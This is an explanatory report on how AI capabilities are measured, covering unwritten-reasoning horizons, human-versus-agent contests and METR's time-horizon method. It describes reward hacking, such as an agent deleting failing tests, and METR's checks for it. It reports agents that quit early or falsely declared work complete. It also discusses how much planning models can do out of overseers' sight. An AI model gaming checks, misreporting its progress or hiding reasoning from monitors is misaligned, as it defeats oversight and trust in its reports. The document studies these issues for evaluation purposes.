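GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. Horizons had doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval 167 to 691 days). To check this without relying on human times, the researchers also measured difficulty by how many reasoning tokens another model, o3-mini, needed for each question. The doubling time on that scale was 437 days. Both doubling times are much longer than the 182 days that METR's original paper reported for software tasks with written reasoning. Ward and colleagues attribute most of the improvement since GPT-4 to reasoning in text.

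The growth rate is uncertain. A LessWrong commenter on the post pointed out that using only measured human times gives a similar doubling time, 349 days, but an interval from 166 days to more than five years. The main analysis also included only one kind of task longer than half an hour. The researchers replied that the trend barely changed when they added other long tasks. But those tasks involve writing code or issuing commands over many turns, and a model can write some of its reasoning in code comments.

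### The jump with GPT-6 Astra

Ward and colleagues projected a no-CoT time horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. GPT-6 Astra seems to have reached that range in September 2026, but its exact horizon depends heavily on assumptions. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the model scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 sets of tasks. A curve fitted to the raw results gave a horizon of two and a half hours, which the researchers considered uninformative because the suite had so few long tasks. Adding ten imaginary sets of tasks, lasting 2 to 96 hours, and assuming that Astra would fail all of them lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Leaving out the sets with no variation in Astra's performance gave 9 minutes. The published range of 8 minutes to an hour therefore depends partly on the researchers' judgment about tasks that nobody has run.

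The results on individual tasks need no such assumption, and they vary greatly.

| Task, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's 50% horizon on this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | 24 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-2 (finding the rule behind colored grids) | 1% | 55% | 6 minutes |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 1.2 minutes |
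| Tower of London (rearranging balls on pegs) | 37% | 70% | 17 seconds |
| KenKen (a number puzzle like Sudoku) | 3% | 15% | 15 seconds |

Chess puzzles and the Tower of London are the tasks that most obviously require looking several moves ahead. Astra improved a lot on both, but its time horizon on them is about a minute or less, so the overall figure of 15 to 40 minutes probably overstates how far Astra can plan without writing anything down.

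Part of the jump may come from a change in design. A standard model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many consecutive steps of computation it can do before writing the next token. After writing a token, it can start again at the first layer with that token as input. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure of this limit, based on the longest chain of computation that does not pass through something people can read. According to Forkast, Astra uses "recurrent depth", which generally means running the same layers several times, allowing more unwritten steps per token. None of these sources isolates how much recurrent depth contributed to the scores.

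### Plans that last for hours

Researchers have traced look-ahead inside language models across a phrase or a line of verse. Tests without written reasoning extend to tasks lasting minutes, or perhaps an hour at most. Agents can complete much longer tasks when they are free to write, and they then rely on the text for much of their planning. This matters to overseers because they can read only the plans that are written down. Ward and colleagues stress that they measured how much reasoning models could do unseen, not whether any model hides its reasoning.

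An agent can reason silently at every turn, so this reasoning could add up over a long job. But its activations for earlier tokens remain available only while those tokens are in the context window. Once the scaffold has summarized the old turns, the agent loses any reason it never wrote down, unless it can work that reason out again.

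## Programmers and models given the same number of hours

An agent that can write out its plans and test them should benefit from extra time. Researchers test this by giving people and agents the same task and the same number of hours, and recording how the quality of each one's best solution changes.

Suppose the owner of the web shop asks a programmer and an agent to speed up the checkout page, which takes four seconds to load. The agent gets it down to two seconds within an hour and to 1.9 by the end of the day. The programmer hasn't made the page any faster by lunchtime but gets it down to one second by evening. Both pass if the limit is two seconds, and only the programmer passes if it is 1.5, but a pass or fail result doesn't show that the agent made almost no progress after the first hour. Plotting both load times against hours worked does. METR (2026) makes a similar criticism of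 its own time-horizon method, which scores tasks as pass or fail and doesn't fully specify how much money or computing an agent may use.

### RE-Bench

The best-known experiment of this kind is now two years old. In November 2024, Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR published RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering problems, which they call environments:

- making a training script run faster
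- writing a fast GPU kernel
- repairing a model whose internal table of words had been scrambled
- predicting the best design for a large training run from small experiments
- building a language model without some of the usual mathematical operations
- training the small model GPT-2 to be a better chatbot
- writing a scaffold that helps GPT-3.5 solve programming problems.

A GPU is a chip that does thousands of calculations at once, and a kernel is a small program that runs on it. The kernel in RE-Bench had to compute running totals, which turn the list 3, 1, 4 into 3, 4, 8. Each total can be computed from the one before, but a program that works through the list in order leaves most of the chip idle. A faster program splits the list into blocks, computes the running totals within all the blocks at the same time, and then adds the sum of the earlier blocks to each total. Further gains come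 from details such as how often data moves between the chip and its memory. A participant can time every new version and keep the fastest.

To compare such different problems, the researchers rescaled the scores so that the solution participants started from counted as 0 and a strong reference solution as 1. The kernel's score depends on the logarithm of its running time. In an invented example where the starting version took 16 milliseconds and the reference took one, a kernel that took four milliseconds would score 0.5, because it had halved the running time twice and matching the reference would require four halvings. A kernel faster than the reference would score above 1.

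Sixty-one human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. About 82% of the attempts improved on the starting solution, and 24% matched or beat the reference solution. The agents, which used models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, could spend eight hours on one long run or split them into shorter runs, such as sixteen of half an hour each, with only the best run counted. This is called best-of-*k* sampling, where *k* is the number of runs.

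With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, and one agent wrote a faster kernel than any of the experts did.

The experts' result at 32 hours is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts, and no expert worked on a problem for 32 hours. Their widening lead after eight hours therefore comes from differences between attempts and doesn't show what one person learns in a week. The evidence about learning is in the first eight hours, when the experts went from scoring almost nothing to a small lead over the models. The models' fourfold advantage at two hours is less impressive than it sounds, since many experts had barely finished reading and setting up.

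### Replicating research papers

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), developed at OpenAI, made a similar comparison over a longer period. Agents must reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. A language model grades the work against 8,316 detailed requirements. Participants never see these requirements, so they can't improve their score by trial and error, as they could with the kernel.

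Eight people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning attempted four of the papers, with three independent attempts at each. OpenAI's o1 worked on the same papers for 36 hours. It took an early lead, but its score mostly leveled off after the first hour, and the people were ahead after 24 hours. On three of the papers, they scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1.

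The human figure is the best of three attempts, while the o1 curve is the average of three runs. Only the person doing best on each paper continued after the first week, and participants could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. A typical researcher working alone would probably have had a smaller lead over o1, or perhaps none.

### The AtCoder finals

In July 2025, people and a model competed live at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo. The heuristic division sets one open-ended optimization problem, and contestants keep submitting improved solutions. According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic*, contestants had ten hours and had to wait at least five minutes between submissions.

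OpenAI's model led for most of the contest. According to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*, it started strongly and briefly lost the lead before regaining it. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, overtook it near the end and finished with a score about 9.5% higher. An OpenAI spokesperson told GovTech that such events test how well models "plan over long time horizons". These contests test planning only loosely, because a contestant can make a lot of progress by submitting, checking the score and trying again.

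Other agents were improving at shorter contests. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that the Japanese company's agent came 21st among about 1,000 participants in May 2025. Sakana AI says the agent later won another live contest against 804 people, using $1,300 of computing.

The 2026 finals gave people more time, with a two-day contest and no submissions accepted overnight (AtCoder, *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*). The organizers also chose a problem designed to help humans succeed. OpenAI's system still won by a wide margin, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed how uncertain this was. The next day, the system solved all five problems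 in the seven-hour algorithmic division, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. OpenAI's models had not been good enough to enter that division the year before.

Each heuristic final consists of a single problem, so neither result is strong evidence about optimization in general. Still, the change in one year is large. In 2025, the best person only just caught up within the ten hours allowed, and in 2026 no one caught up in two days.

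### Why the curves crossed

The usual explanation is that models start fast and then stall, while people start slowly and learn from their failed attempts. The fast start is well documented. The stall could mean either that the agent stops working or that it keeps working without making progress.

In PaperBench, most of the models often ended their runs early, claiming that they had finished or could not solve a problem. When Starace and colleagues used a scaffold that prevented this and prompted the model to work step by step, o1's average score on all 20 papers rose from 13.2% to 24.4%. Raising the time limit from 12 hours to 36 then added only 1.6 percentage points. Stopping early had lowered o1's score a lot, but it can't explain why the extra 24 hours helped so little.

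More recent agents have also given up too soon. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long research projects in which the agents spent less than half of their budgets for model use. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. In one run, an agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and never changed its approach again, although it had 110 hours left. The paper suggests that agents misjudge what they can do in an hour because they learned from human data, and people can't revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon.

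Whether more time helps an agent depends partly on who decides how long it runs. *Into the Unknown* (2026) compared 135 submissions by nine agents on open research problems and found no sign that longer runs produced better work. But few agents used nearly all their time, and some may have run longer because they were struggling. *AutoDataBench* (2026) provides better evidence because its researchers varied the time limit. They had the model Kimi K3 write practice tasks for training another model. Raising the limit from 45 to 180 minutes increased Kimi K3's score from 0.184 to 0.541. The tasks had to be the right difficulty, which Kimi K3 could check only by running the other model on its drafts. With more time, it could test and revise them more often.

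The lead can also change over time when models are compared only with each other. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), two models spent 12 hours on a dungeon game, revising their solutions in response to feedback. After two hours, GPT-5.4 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 9.3 to 7.9. GPT-5.4 then barely improved, finishing on 9.9, while Opus 4.8 reached 17.1. Stalling seems to be a weakness of particular models that others have partly overcome.

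### Agents that run out of ideas

METR proposed another explanation, which its researchers call the apple-picking model. If an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, it will quickly find the ones within its reach and then have little left to find, however long it runs. A second agent of the same type would mostly find the same improvements. This would explain why an agent that beats a person on a $1,000 budget doesn't achieve twice as much with $2,000.

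METR defined the expenditure horizon as the budget at which a person and an agent would make equal progress. It measured this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which programmers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that another 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labor, based on interviews and an AI model's review of the contributions.

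METR then spent up to $10,000 per run on agents that started from a record of 85.56 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up under repeated timing. GPT-5.5 improved the record by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, mostly by adjusting settings. These two models' expenditure horizons were $2,300 and $3,300, which would pay for about 15 and 22 hours of human work at METR's wage of $150 an hour. These estimates are loose. The horizon of Opus 4.8 would fall to $120 if a 1% improvement really cost people $1,000, and rise to $14,400 if it cost $10,000. METR also thinks its own scaffold wasted money, since experiments made up 70–90% of most runs' costs.

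The interviews support the view that people benefit from failure. The two contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, and one described about 20 hours of tinkering before a single record. Once an idea worked, carrying it out was usually quick. Such a person would look stuck for most of the run, but might be learning what leads to the next improvement.

METR's results also give reason not to generalize from the AtCoder finals. Dozens of people had already worked on the speedrun over two years, and earlier agents had contributed too, so the easiest gains were gone. However, The Decoder notes that the tests left out newer models such as Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.

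### Forty hours of experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) is a larger comparison that includes some of the newest models. It uses eight new AI research problems. A typical one was to choose which web pages to train a small model on. Each participant had 40 hours of computing on one GPU, to use within 120 hours. Participants only designed experiments and interpreted the results. The same coding agent, based on Opus 4.8, did the programming for everyone, so the models gained no advantage from typing quickly.

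The 24 human experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They were paid to study the relevant research for 4 to 16 hours before starting. They could not use AI to plan experiments or interpret results. In the table, a final score of 1 equals the best expert attempt at each problem and 0 equals a weak starting solution. The last column compares how efficiently participants used the GPU. A value of 2 means the model reached the same score in half the GPU time.

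| Model | Final score | GPU efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.01 | 0.84 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.13 | 1.60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.14 | 2.30 |

The experts do not appear to have been catching up with Opus 5.5. When Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the results as if every run had ended earlier, the model's advantage in efficiency stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 from ten GPU hours onward. The best models also stall less than earlier ones did. After 30 GPU hours, 43% of runs by Fable 5.1 still improved, compared with 21% of runs by GPT-5.

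The human experts were better than the models at some habits that should help in a long project, but this was not enough for them to win this contest. The strongest experts began by measuring how much a result varied by chance, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. The experts usually changed one thing at a time, and they proposed about twice as many experiments per run as the best models.

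The lead in final scores is small, with a 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5 of 1.01 to 1.31. Each problem had only about three human attempts, but the comparison favors the people because it sets a model's average against the best of those attempts. The set-up may have favored the models because the experts had to get used to describing every experiment to a coding agent. A monitor rejected more than five of the experts' proposals per run, mostly for being too vague, but rejections became much rarer with practice, and rejected proposals used no GPU time.

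The result fits Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 finding that models usually match or beat skilled people on coding and optimization tasks. In 2024, people overtook the agents within a working day. By late 2026, there is no clear sign that people overtake the best models within two days of contest time or 40 GPU hours on new problems with quick scoring. It is unknown how a contest of several weeks would end.

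### Cost, teamwork and feedback

A fair comparison could give both sides the same budget instead of the same number of hours. In TasteVal, the experts worked for a median of 67 hours, and the models' runs took a median of 48. An average human run cost $9,123, while an average run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, including the GPU. With equal budgets, the model could have made more than 30 attempts for each human one. Whether the extra attempts would have helped much depends on whether they differed from one another, which is the question behind the apple-picking model.

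Many programmers work with an agent rather than compete against it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of active work to speed up a training script, helped by either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. The pilot measures the benefit of a better assistant, but it had no group working unaided, so it can't show how much either model helped.

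Most of these contests also give a score on demand, which real research seldom does. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, but developers find it harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America notes. To see how much the models relied on feedback, Jaffe and Sherburn removed the scores from four of their problems and told the models only that a hidden test existed.

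Without scores, the GPU efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts never attempted this version, so they might have done worse too. Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it expected in the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and its scores on that data often predicted the real ones poorly.

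## Measuring models by how long tasks take people

A contest has one problem, or a few of about the same size, so its results show little about how success changes as tasks get longer. Someone deciding whether to give an agent a ten-minute repair or a two-week rewrite needs results on tasks of many lengths, measured on one scale. METR's time horizon is such a scale. Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and METR has since revised its set of tasks twice. The original set, TH1 (March 2025), was followed by TH1.1 (January 2026) and TH2 (November 2026).

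### The tasks and the people who timed them

TH1 has 170 tasks from three sources. The shortest 66 each cover a single step in a software developer's work and take a person one to 30 seconds. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take a minute to 30 hours. The last seven are the RE-Bench problems, which all count as eight hours long. A program scores every task.

| Human time | Example from TH1 |
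|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script out of four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to a new format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Write GPU code that makes a tool for testing stock trades 30 times faster |

METR hired people, whom it calls baseliners, to attempt the tasks. They had worked in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity for about five years on average, and their roughly 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in total. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person finishes in an hour and another in four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean suits a scale on which going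 from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty. METR had no human times for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so its researchers estimated them.

Human baseliners succeeded in 286 of their 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. METR wanted to measure how long successful attempts take rather than how often people succeed, so a determined person might do better. Still, people also fail at long tasks, so a model's 50% horizon is not the point at which people start to outperform it.

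### What counts as a success

METR first tries a new model on a few practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix technical faults. It then runs the model several times on each task in the main suite, because results vary between runs. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task, and METR now uses six. The process takes at least a week or two.

METR counts every run as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. For RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score people reached in attempts of seven to nine hours.

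Models sometimes pass a task by reward hacking, which means exploiting the test or its checker instead of doing the intended work. For example, an agent asked to repair the web shop could delete the tests that fail. METR looks for such runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and correct the scores where necessary. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens, since too small a budget would make its horizon look shorter than it is.

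Failed runs can show which abilities a model lacks. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a model released about a year later.

| Main reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong calculation or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating actions that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

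The biggest change is that o1 rarely repeated a failed action. Because o1 solved more tasks than GPT-4, its failures came from harder ones, so they don't necessarily mean it was worse at planning or more likely to give up. But the counts suggest that a model's time horizon can grow a lot because it recovers from mistakes, even if its plans don't improve much.

### Fitting the curve

Each task now has a human time, *t*, and a share of runs in which the agent succeeded. METR fits a logistic curve to these results, which falls smoothly from nearly 100% on very short tasks to nearly zero on very long ones. Its equation is

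log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* · log₂(*t*).

Here *p* is the predicted chance of success and *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds. A chance of 80% means odds of four to one, and a chance of 50% means even odds, whose logarithm is zero. The term log₂(*t*) rises by one whenever the task doubles in length. The parameter *β* determines how steeply success falls, and *α* then determines where along the scale it falls. At the 50% horizon the left side is zero, so *β* · log₂(*t*) = *α*, and therefore

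T₅₀ = 2^(*α*/*β*).

METR also limits the influence of large groups of similar tasks by dividing each task's weight by the square root of the group's size, so a group of nine tasks counts as three.

GPT-5's results from August 2025 show how the formula works. METR reported a horizon of 137 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to a summary on the forum LessWrong (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Those two numbers determine the curve. Going from 25 minutes to 137 takes log₂(137/25) ≈ 2.45 doublings, and the log odds of success fall from log 4 ≈ 1.39 to zero. This gives *β* ≈ 1.39/2.45 ≈ 0.57, so each doubling in task length cuts the odds of success by about 43%.

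An eight-hour task is 480 minutes long, which is log₂(480/137) ≈ 1.81 doublings beyond the horizon. The log-odds of success are then −0.57 × 1.81 ≈ −1.03, so the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^1.03), or about 26%. The same calculation gives the rest of this table.

| Human time | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
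| 4 hours | 39% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

Success rates decline gradually as tasks get longer. GPT-5 can be expected to complete an occasional job many times longer than its horizon, and to fail about one five-minute job in 16. For someone who needs reliable work, the 80% horizon is more useful than the 50% horizon. In the 2025 paper, models' 80% horizons were a sixth to a quarter as long as their 50% horizons.

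Extending the curve to 99% gives GPT-5 a horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish horizons at that level because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could change the result. The shape of the curve is also an assumption. Fithian (2026) fitted more flexible curves in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from three minutes to 30 minutes is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

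### From two seconds to an hour

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour in March 2025. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, which showed that horizons had doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). At 80% success, the doubling time was almost the same, 204 days.

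Kwa and colleagues trusted the doubling time more than any single horizon. Tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in how hard they are for a model, so if the suite happens to contain tasks that are unusually easy for models, every model's horizon comes out too long. But if all the horizons are twice as long as they should be, the doubling time stays the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler recalculated the results with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while plausible errors in the human times moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

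Progress may already have been speeding up. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes, clearly above the long-run trend. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the horizon was doubling around every 135 days that year, compared with about every 185 days in 2024.

### Different tasks, different growth

TH1.1 also showed faster recent growth, but this was partly because METR had changed the tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228. Some old tasks had confusing instructions, scoring errors or checkers that were easy to cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31.

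| Model | Horizon on TH1 (minutes) | Horizon on TH1.1 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

Most of these changes fall within the margins of error, but the trend is steeper because horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as that of the 2023 version of GPT-4 on TH1 and 59 times as long on TH1.1, although neither model had changed. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131.

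METR explains that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and that it had no strict rule for choosing them. A doubling time therefore depends on the particular collection of tasks as well as on the models. It is robust to errors that affect all the tasks alike, as ErnestScribbler found, but less robust to changes in which tasks are included.

### Other kinds of work

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, takes its tasks from large open-source projects, such as the plotting library matplotlib. People estimated how long each task would take a programmer who already knows the code. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to this test, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models released in 2024 on METR's own tasks. The difference may come from the time estimates. If the easy tasks take an outsider much longer than estimated,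 the weaker models' measured horizons are too short, which makes progress look faster than it was.

On a small set of real fixes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A fix that takes a maintainer 15 minutes could count as a task of anywhere from 75 minutes to four and a half hours. The agents succeeded as often as expected from the contractors' times, but less often than expected from the maintainers' times, so METR's time horizons are a poor guide to how much of an experienced employee's day a model could take over.

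Outside software, METR has found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon is two hours on software and two minutes on making coffee, a factor of 60, or about six doublings. If horizons for physical work also doubled every 131 days, they would be roughly two years behind those for software. Whether they grow that fast matters more than the size of the gap, and it can't be determined from METR's software tasks.

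### Running out of long tasks

METR can locate the 50% point only if the model fails some tasks. If a model passed every task in the suite, the curve would not fall to 50% within the data, and the horizon could be almost any length above the longest task. Even if the model failed a few tasks, the estimate would depend on a handful of results, and one faulty task or undetected reward hack could change it by hours.

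Early in 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, warned against taking the number literally. An early version of the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, had an estimated horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which cites The Decoder. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its public chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

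In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 only 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. METR couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities and said it would have to develop harder tasks to do so. By September, METR was relying heavily on other evidence. Its review of Claude Mythos 5.1 drew on 212 benchmark scores supplied by Anthropic, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and METR (2026) described its own tests as a complement to these.

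### The November 2026 update

METR created TH2 to address the shortage. It adds tasks that should take people far longer than the earlier ones, along with more open-ended work. The 27-hour figure comes from the TH2 tasks that a program can check. Kinniment and colleagues estimated that horizons on those tasks were doubling every 3.6 months, with an interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months.

| Tasks and period | Doubling time (interval) | Growth per year |
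|---|---|---|
| TH1, 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days (166–240) | 3.4 times |
| TH1, models since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6 times |
| TH1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| TH1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| TH2, November 2026 | about 110 days (64–149) | 10 times |

The new doubling time is much shorter than the original seven months, but it lies between the two TH1.1 estimates for recent models, so it is not evidence that progress has sped up again since January. Some press reports, including Newsroom America's, say the original chart showed a doubling every four months. The chart in the 2025 paper showed a doubling every seven months. Four months is close to the TH1.1 figure for models since 2023.

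Going from a one-hour horizon in March 2025 to a 27-hour horizon in November 2026 takes about 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. This rough figure falls inside the fitted estimate's interval, but it can't replace that estimate because the two horizons come from different tasks.

News reports also described the result as a "work week". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the phrase to The Information, which named GPT-6 Astra as one of the models. A horizon of 27 hours is closer to three and a half working days, and even at that length the models fail half the time. The claim is true in the weaker sense that they can complete some week-long tasks. If their success rate falls with task length as steeply as GPT-5's did, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed at about 42% of 40-hour tasks. The 80% horizon, the task length at which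 a model succeeds four times out of five, would be between four and a half and seven hours if it is still four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

Kinniment and colleagues also found weaker results on costlier tasks, so length is not the only thing that makes a task hard. They found that models usually match or beat skilled people on coding and optimization tasks, but this comparison measures something different from the horizon. A model can fail half of all 27-hour tasks and still do as well as the people METR hired, if those people fail about as often.

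### Tasks that need judgment

A program can reliably check a result only if someone has decided in advance what a good result looks like. In research, making that decision is much of the difficulty. METR therefore included tasks that experts have to score, and the models did worse on these.

In one of them, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers judged the designs. To do this well, a model has to choose something worth measuring and foresee how another model might cheat. It gets no score along the way that would let it improve by trial and error.

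METR's staff found none of the designs useful, yet METR describes the performance of Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models as "borderline above the bar". These can both be true if the bar is lower than usefulness, since a new researcher's design might be competent enough to pass review without being one that METR would spend money on. Faisal writes in the article's summary that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work, which appears to be wrong about the newest models.

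The models' rating rose within a year, but nobody can convert a rating in words into hours, so it is hard to say whether judgment is improving as fast as coding. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used LMCA, a collection of rated conceptual arguments, in its September review of Opus 5.5. That review focused on difficult long-horizon work but needed only five tasks, including a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun (METR, 2026). These arguments take little time to read, so if a model judges them poorly, task length is not the cause, and a longer horizon on coding tasks might not help.

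The earlier review of Mythos 5 found that, on an open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. It also sometimes misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. The poor choices are failures of planning, not execution, and a test suite that specifies the measure of success in advance will not detect them.

METR (2026) believed the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its results on the restricted speedrun and information from Anthropic. But METR still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

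### From 27 hours to 200

Forecasters often extend the trend to much longer tasks. Two hundred hours is five working weeks, enough for a small project. Going from 27 hours to 200 takes log₂(200/27) ≈ 2.9 doublings. Multiplying that by the doubling time gives the projected time from the November update to 200-hour tasks.

| Doubling time | Wait | 200-hour horizon reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months | 6 months | May 2027 |
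| 3.6 months | 10 months | October 2027 |
| 4.9 months | 14 months | January 2028 |

The interval for the doubling time alone produces a range of eight months. The starting point is also uncertain. METR's intervals for single models have often extended by a factor of about two in each direction, as GPT-5's did on TH1.1. Reaching 200 hours takes one more doubling if the true horizon in November was 13.5 hours, and one fewer if it was 54 hours. Combining the extremes gives dates from March 2027 to June 2028.

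Small differences in the doubling time also compound. After a year, a 27-hour horizon would grow to about 150 hours (less than a month of work) at the slow end of the interval and about 1,400 hours (most of a working year) at the fast end.

All these dates assume that the trend continues. So far, simple extrapolation has been reasonably accurate, though it has tended to be too cautious over longer periods. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues projected that models would reach a month of work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. At the current rate, that would happen around September 2027. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a middle range of 15 to 40. By March, Cotra considered this much too conservative because of Opus 4.6. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original prediction, although it comes from a harder set of tasks.

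Even a correct extrapolation would describe only tasks like METR's. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolated horizons are already dozens of times longer than those OpenAI and Google observe in their own work.

Checking a 200-hour horizon would also be expensive. METR would need tasks of that length and longer, and people to attempt them. At the $150 an hour METR used to price human work on the speedrun, one 200-hour attempt would cost $30,000. Three attempts at each of ten tasks would cost $900,000, and if people failed as often as they did on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, about half of that money would go to attempts that produced no usable completion time.

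## How reliable the human times and fitted curves are

A 50% time horizon depends on the model, how long people took to do the tasks, and the curve METR fits to the results. METR publishes much of its data, so outsiders have redone the calculation with different assumptions about the human times and the curve.

### Who the baseliners are and what they earn

For HCAST, which supplies most of the tasks in TH1 and TH1.1, METR hired 140 baseliners, who made 563 attempts. METR found them mainly through its employees' professional networks, and they typically had more than three years of experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities. *Against the METR graph*, a January 2026 critique by Nathan Witkin, takes these details from METR's papers. Witkin estimates that each task had only about three successful attempts. He argues that so few people from one social network can't represent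 software engineers in general, let alone humans.

METR compares its baseliners only to new hires or freelancers. In METR's note on the measure's limits, Thomas Kwa adds that top engineers, such as those at AI labs, would be faster. The narrow sample is mainly a problem for readers who take the hours to describe an average person or an expert.

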